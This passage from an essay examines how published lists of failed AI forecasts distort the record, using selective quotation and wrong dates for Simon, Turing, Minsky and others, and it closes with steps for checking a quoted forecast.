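Several newer lists make the selection effect worse by design. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes 44 statements by 30 people and excludes any whose deadline had not passed by late August 2026. Its 21 statements from 2016 onwards all have horizons of less than eleven years, because a longer forecast from that period couldn't have failed yet. Keenable reports that only two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but pessimists mostly name distant dates or none, so a list of missed deadlines will include few of them.

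The list also counts repeated statements separately, so Elon Musk accounts for six entries. It includes Shane Legg for a date he had called plausible but not likely, at the early end of a range of probabilities. Keenable is open about these choices and says the list isn't a census. Boys Who Cried AI is less careful, counting the Life quotation as a failed forecast by Minsky without mentioning that he denied it.

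*2025 in ai predictions*, part of a yearly collection by the blogger jessicata, lists forecasts that are still open and grades old ones when they fall due. Most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. Jessicata calls the collection a convenience sample, prefers specific predictions about the near future, and warns that people who make notable predictions of this kind are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate what share of researchers expect human-level AI soon, but it is a good place to find individual cases.

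David Krueger, a machine learning professor, said in 2025 that "the real AI is coming" and that "I think we've got about 5 years". He didn't define "real AI" in the quoted passage, but he expected it to cause near-total unemployment at best, so he evidently meant AI at or above human level. His forecast is at the lower end of the five-to-seven-year range, and the wording "I think" makes it fairly firm. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people, for less money, in most jobs, weighted by how much power the jobs carry.

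The collection also quotes Sam Altman's forecast, which Kokotajlo and colleagues reported without quoting. Altman said he thought AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Because he said "probably", this counts as an endorsement, though he did not define AGI there.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* covers company leaders and several kinds of forecasters separately and lists each group's strengths and weaknesses. Its table gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI, rather than a median date. For company leaders, that year was 2026 as of January 2025.

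The best way to test whether forecasters always give the same number of years is to follow the same people over time. Someone who always said "twenty years", or "five", would move their predicted date later with every update. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 13 people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, a company that sells AI forecasting tools. Most of them moved their median dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

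FutureSearch had to leave most of the famous people in AI out of its tracker because they don't make specific predictions or don't update them. The tracker's author chose the forecasters by judgement and admits that saying they all use the same definition is "a bit of a stretch". The tracker records changes of mind well, but it covers only 13 people who like to publish precise forecasts, an even smaller group than the one in the 2012 collection.

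## How forecasts change in later retellings

People who compile old forecasts can distort the record by choosing unusual ones or by copying them wrongly. Most copying errors make AI researchers look more reckless than they were. Retellings of Herbert Simon's best-known sentence contain several such errors, but its fame has also drawn attention away from a bolder forecast he made in the same year.

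### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Simon (1960) wrote in *The New Science of Management Decision* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser reproduces the surrounding passage, which is about the jobs people would hold in 1980. The famous sentence begins with "Technologically". In the next sentence, which begins with "Economically", Simon predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs on rough ground, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and in some face-to-face services.

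Simon expected people to do less of an organisation's daily work and more maintenance of the system that did that work. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* and Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon* all start the quotation after "Technologically" and leave out what he said about human jobs. A reader could easily think he predicted that people would have nothing left to do.

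Someone has a comparative advantage in the job where they do best relative to the competition, even if the competition is better at everything. Langlois (2002) quotes an example from Simon in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose computers are 1,000 times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only 100 times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. While computer time is scarce, a firm gains more by automating the bookkeeping, so it will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The stenographers have a comparative advantage in dictation even though the computer is much faster at it.

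Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon left so many areas to people. But Simon's example of the stenographers shows that he could leave a job to people and still expect machines to be better at it. On this more literal reading, he predicted that machines would be *able* to do every job by 1980, and that which jobs they did would depend on costs.

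The literal reading has better support. In another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He added that a prediction of this kind "says nothing of how we shall use them". Langlois, who quotes these passages, writes that Simon always held that computers would soon be able to do essentially any mental task. Simon may not have meant one general machine, since his famous sentence would also be true if each job had its own specialised machine.

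People still confuse what a machine can do with what employers use it for. Keenable's *From Minsky to Musk, confident short-horizon AI forecasts keep outrunning reality* includes Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. As evidence of failure, it cites a remark that nobody had yet replaced a single radiologist. The forecast may well have failed, but a hospital could keep its radiologists even if a program read scans better than they did. (Hinton invited the confusion by saying in the same breath that people should stop training radiologists.)

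### Wrong dates

All three retellings date Simon's sentence to 1965, the year he published *The shape of automation for men and management*. A description of a later volume, *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems*, names the three subjects of Simon's book. Two of them match the titles of his 1960 texts, so the book evidently reprinted both. Counting from the reprint's date, as Boys Who Cried AI does, moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

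Wrong dates can also make one statement look like several. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* has separate entries for Simon in 1957, 1958 and 1965. The first two come from a single talk, which he gave in November 1957 and published with Allen Newell the next year, and the third dates from 1960. His predictions therefore appear to span eight years instead of three. Small errors like this help create the impression that researchers repeatedly made the same promise.

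The same list gives Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 as an example of researchers predicting that AGI is "imminent", and places it under a heading for the years 2020 to 2025. Legg made the forecast 17 years before 2028. That date hasn't passed yet, although the forecast appears among predictions described as having "turned out to be far too optimistic".

### Translation, expert systems and the Fifth Generation

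A list can make a narrow forecast look like a general one by putting it under the wrong heading. Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* quotes the 1957 chess prediction accurately but labels it an "AGIRecord".

The 1954 machine translation forecast fits the story of five-year promises unusually well. A team from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated machine translation and, according to later accounts, set a deadline of three to five years. In 1966 an advisory committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and none was in immediate prospect. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes.

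*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* correctly describes what the Georgetown forecast predicted, but groups it with Simon's and Minsky's forecasts and concludes that "Timelines are almost always too short". The Georgetown forecast is not evidence of when anyone expected human-level AI, though the conclusion may be a fair warning about AI products.

The wording is also uncertain. The list says the researchers expected translation to be "a solved problem", while the article in The Wire Science says they expected to perfect it. Since the list doesn't quote the team, a reader can't tell whether the researchers meant all texts or only some kinds, or whether they hedged the forecast.

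The Georgetown team's translation forecast would imply human-level AI only if the team believed that good translation requires general understanding. That view has some merit. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would probably need programs with at least a primitive notion of meaning, and that this might take some time. But the team's deadline of three to five years suggests they thought translation was a much easier problem.

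Accounts of the expert systems of the 1980s have changed in a similar way. Companies wanted these programs for specific jobs. By 1988 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 40 of them, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, remembered thinking that broad AI might still be many years away but that systems for narrow tasks seemed close.

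*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, as saying in 1981 that "machines are going to be far more intelligent than the most intelligent humans" in the kinds of intelligent behaviour people would need in the future. He gives no date in the quotation. The list then adds, without quoting him, that he predicted expert systems would revolutionise every industry "within the decade". A hasty reader could combine the two sentences into a ten-year forecast of superhuman AI, which neither contains.

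Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to judge. Russell and Norvig call it a ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build "intelligent computers", and describe AI as one part of a broad effort that included chip design. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* describes a $400 million project to create, within ten years, computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and "reason like humans". The original plan would show whether the planners promised that last ability in those words, which would come close to promising human-level AI, or only wanted programs that could draw logical conclusions. In the second case, "like humans" is a considerable exaggeration.

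Even the more ambitious version is a government's plan rather than a researcher's estimate. A government can fund a project that its own scientists expect to fall short, so the missed goals don't show that any of those scientists thought success by 1992 was more likely than not.

Some journalists of the time exaggerated in the same way as the later lists. A 1982 article in Fortune opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough. But most of the article was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work, and it ended by saying that computer "thought" would need many more years to rise above "the idiot level". In 1984 the same writer reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent AI researcher, thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had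 made practical.

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on these expectations at its annual meeting. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field, who worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter". The name, which recalled nuclear winter, referred to a sequence in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would then cut back, and serious research would end.

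At the panel, senior researchers were publicly trying to lower expectations, which counts against presenting the 1980s as a second round of broken promises of human-level AI. Their colleagues may not all have been cautious. McDermott's remark about four years implies that newcomers were less worried, and he didn't say exactly what people were expecting.

### Turing's 70%

A retelling can keep a number and attach it to the wrong thing. Brooks writes that Alan Turing expected a computer in the year 2000 to have "a 70% chance of fooling a person". In Turing's paper of 1950, the average judge has at most a 70% chance of making the *right* identification after five minutes of questions. The chance that the machine fools the judge is therefore

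P(fooled) = 1 − P(right), which is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A program that fooled 35% of judges in 2000 would have met Turing's forecast and fallen far short of Brooks's version.

Brooks's figure of 70% would be very strange in Turing's own game. A judge who couldn't tell the person from the computer would still be right about half the time, so to fool the judge 70% of the time, the computer would have to seem more human than the person. Brooks describes a simpler test, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In that test 70% is possible, because a trusting judge might call almost any partner human.

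This is an easy mistake to make, and Brooks is more careful with Turing's other figures. He converts a billion binary digits into 128 megabytes, which is about right. The error doesn't affect Turing's fifty-year timeline, but it makes him look much more optimistic than he was about what a machine would achieve by then.

### The Minsky quotation without the denial

Two of three current lists, Keenable and Boys Who Cried AI, include the quotation Life attributed to Minsky about a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", but leave out his denial. The third, *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, doesn't include the quotation. Three lists are too few to show how common the omission is, but the denial isn't obscure, since Muehlhauser found it in two histories of AI and in a published interview with Minsky.

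The lists also add details that make the forecast seem better established. Boys Who Cried AI gives its source as an interview in Life, but the article was a reporter's feature about a robot. It says the prediction "relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI" (programs that work with explicit symbols and rules), but the quotation gives no technical basis for the dates. Keenable cites a secondary website rather than the magazine. It also links the failed forecast to a pattern of unmet expectations that "eventually fed AI's second winter" in the late 1980s. The lists don't mention that the quotation is disputed.

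Keenable's "From Minsky to Musk" relies heavily on Minsky's forecast, the only one of six on the page in which an AI researcher predicts human-level AI. Three of the others are by Elon Musk, who isn't an AI researcher, Hinton's is about radiology, and Dario Amodei's is about how much code AI would write. Minsky's is also the only forecast from before 2016, and without it the page would cover about nine years.

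### Denying the real forecasts

Despite these corrections, at least one founder, Simon, did set a short deadline for human-level AI. In his 1960 essay on the corporation, which Langlois quotes, he wrote that duplicating "the problem-solving and information-handling capabilities of the brain" was not far off, and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade".

Simon thought people were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which may be why he allowed twenty years for "any work". But human-level AI is about intellectual work, most of which is problem solving and information handling. "Surprising" also implies much better than even odds. This is a signed endorsement of something very close to human-level AI by 1970. The founders' better-known papers contain no forecast as early as this. The shortest central estimate in them is I.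 J. Good's sixteen years.

Ten years was also the point after which Simon would be surprised, so his median date must have been earlier. Suppose "surprising" means that he gave success a 90% chance by 1970, and that the chance rose evenly over the decade. It would have reached 50% after

10 × 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 years,

which is inside the five-to-seven-year band. If he expected success towards the end of the decade, as seems more natural for a difficult project, his median might have been eight or nine years. He gave no such figures, so nobody should quote him as having said "five to seven years". But he was clearly more optimistic than the famous twenty-year sentence suggests.

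"Duplicating" is arguably vague. Langlois wrote in 2002 that computers might or might not have already duplicated the brain's abilities, depending on what one counts. He also reports that Simon told an interviewer in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess. That is hard to accept if "duplicating" those abilities means matching them, since no computer of 1970 or 1994 could solve nearly as wide a range of problems as a person could. The interview is better evidence that people judge their own forecasts generously than that Simon's came true.

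This sentence would help critics of AI forecasts more than "any work that a man can do", because its deadline is half as long. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* has three entries for Simon but omits this sentence, and lists compiled from other lists will continue to omit it.

Critics and defenders can also cite different parts of the same source to support their views. Brooks denies that the researchers working on simulated blocks expected human-level intelligence soon, but he writes in the same essay that the founders at times believed their goal was fairly near. These statements are compatible, since a goal twenty years away can still seem fairly near, but citing only one of them would be misleading.

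Qualifications can make it too easy to dismiss a forecast. Ben Goertzel's ten-year forecast depended on ample funding, but it was still a meaningful prediction. A defender who quotes only the 500 years from McCarthy's range of five to 500 years distorts it as much as a critic who quotes only the five. Some short forecasts, such as Peter Voss's in 2006, have no qualification that would excuse them.

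### Checking a quoted forecast

A few steps would have caught most of these errors:

1. Find the first publication and count the years from its date, not from the date of a reprint.
2. Read the whole sentence, including its opening words, and the paragraph around it. Note any conditions and any work the speaker leaves to people.
3. Write down exactly what the speaker expected a machine to do, and ignore the heading that a list has put above the quotation.
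4. Turn any percentage around. If a judge is right 70% of the time, check that the retelling has the machine winning the other 30%.
5. If a reporter is the only source for the words, look for a denial or correction by the speaker.
6. Read what else the speaker wrote at about the same time, which may include a longer deadline or a shorter one.

A writer who can't find the original forecast should name the retelling as the source. "According to a later list, the Georgetown team expected to solve translation in three to five years" is a weaker claim than "the Georgetown team promised to solve translation", but the list alone doesn't support the stronger one.
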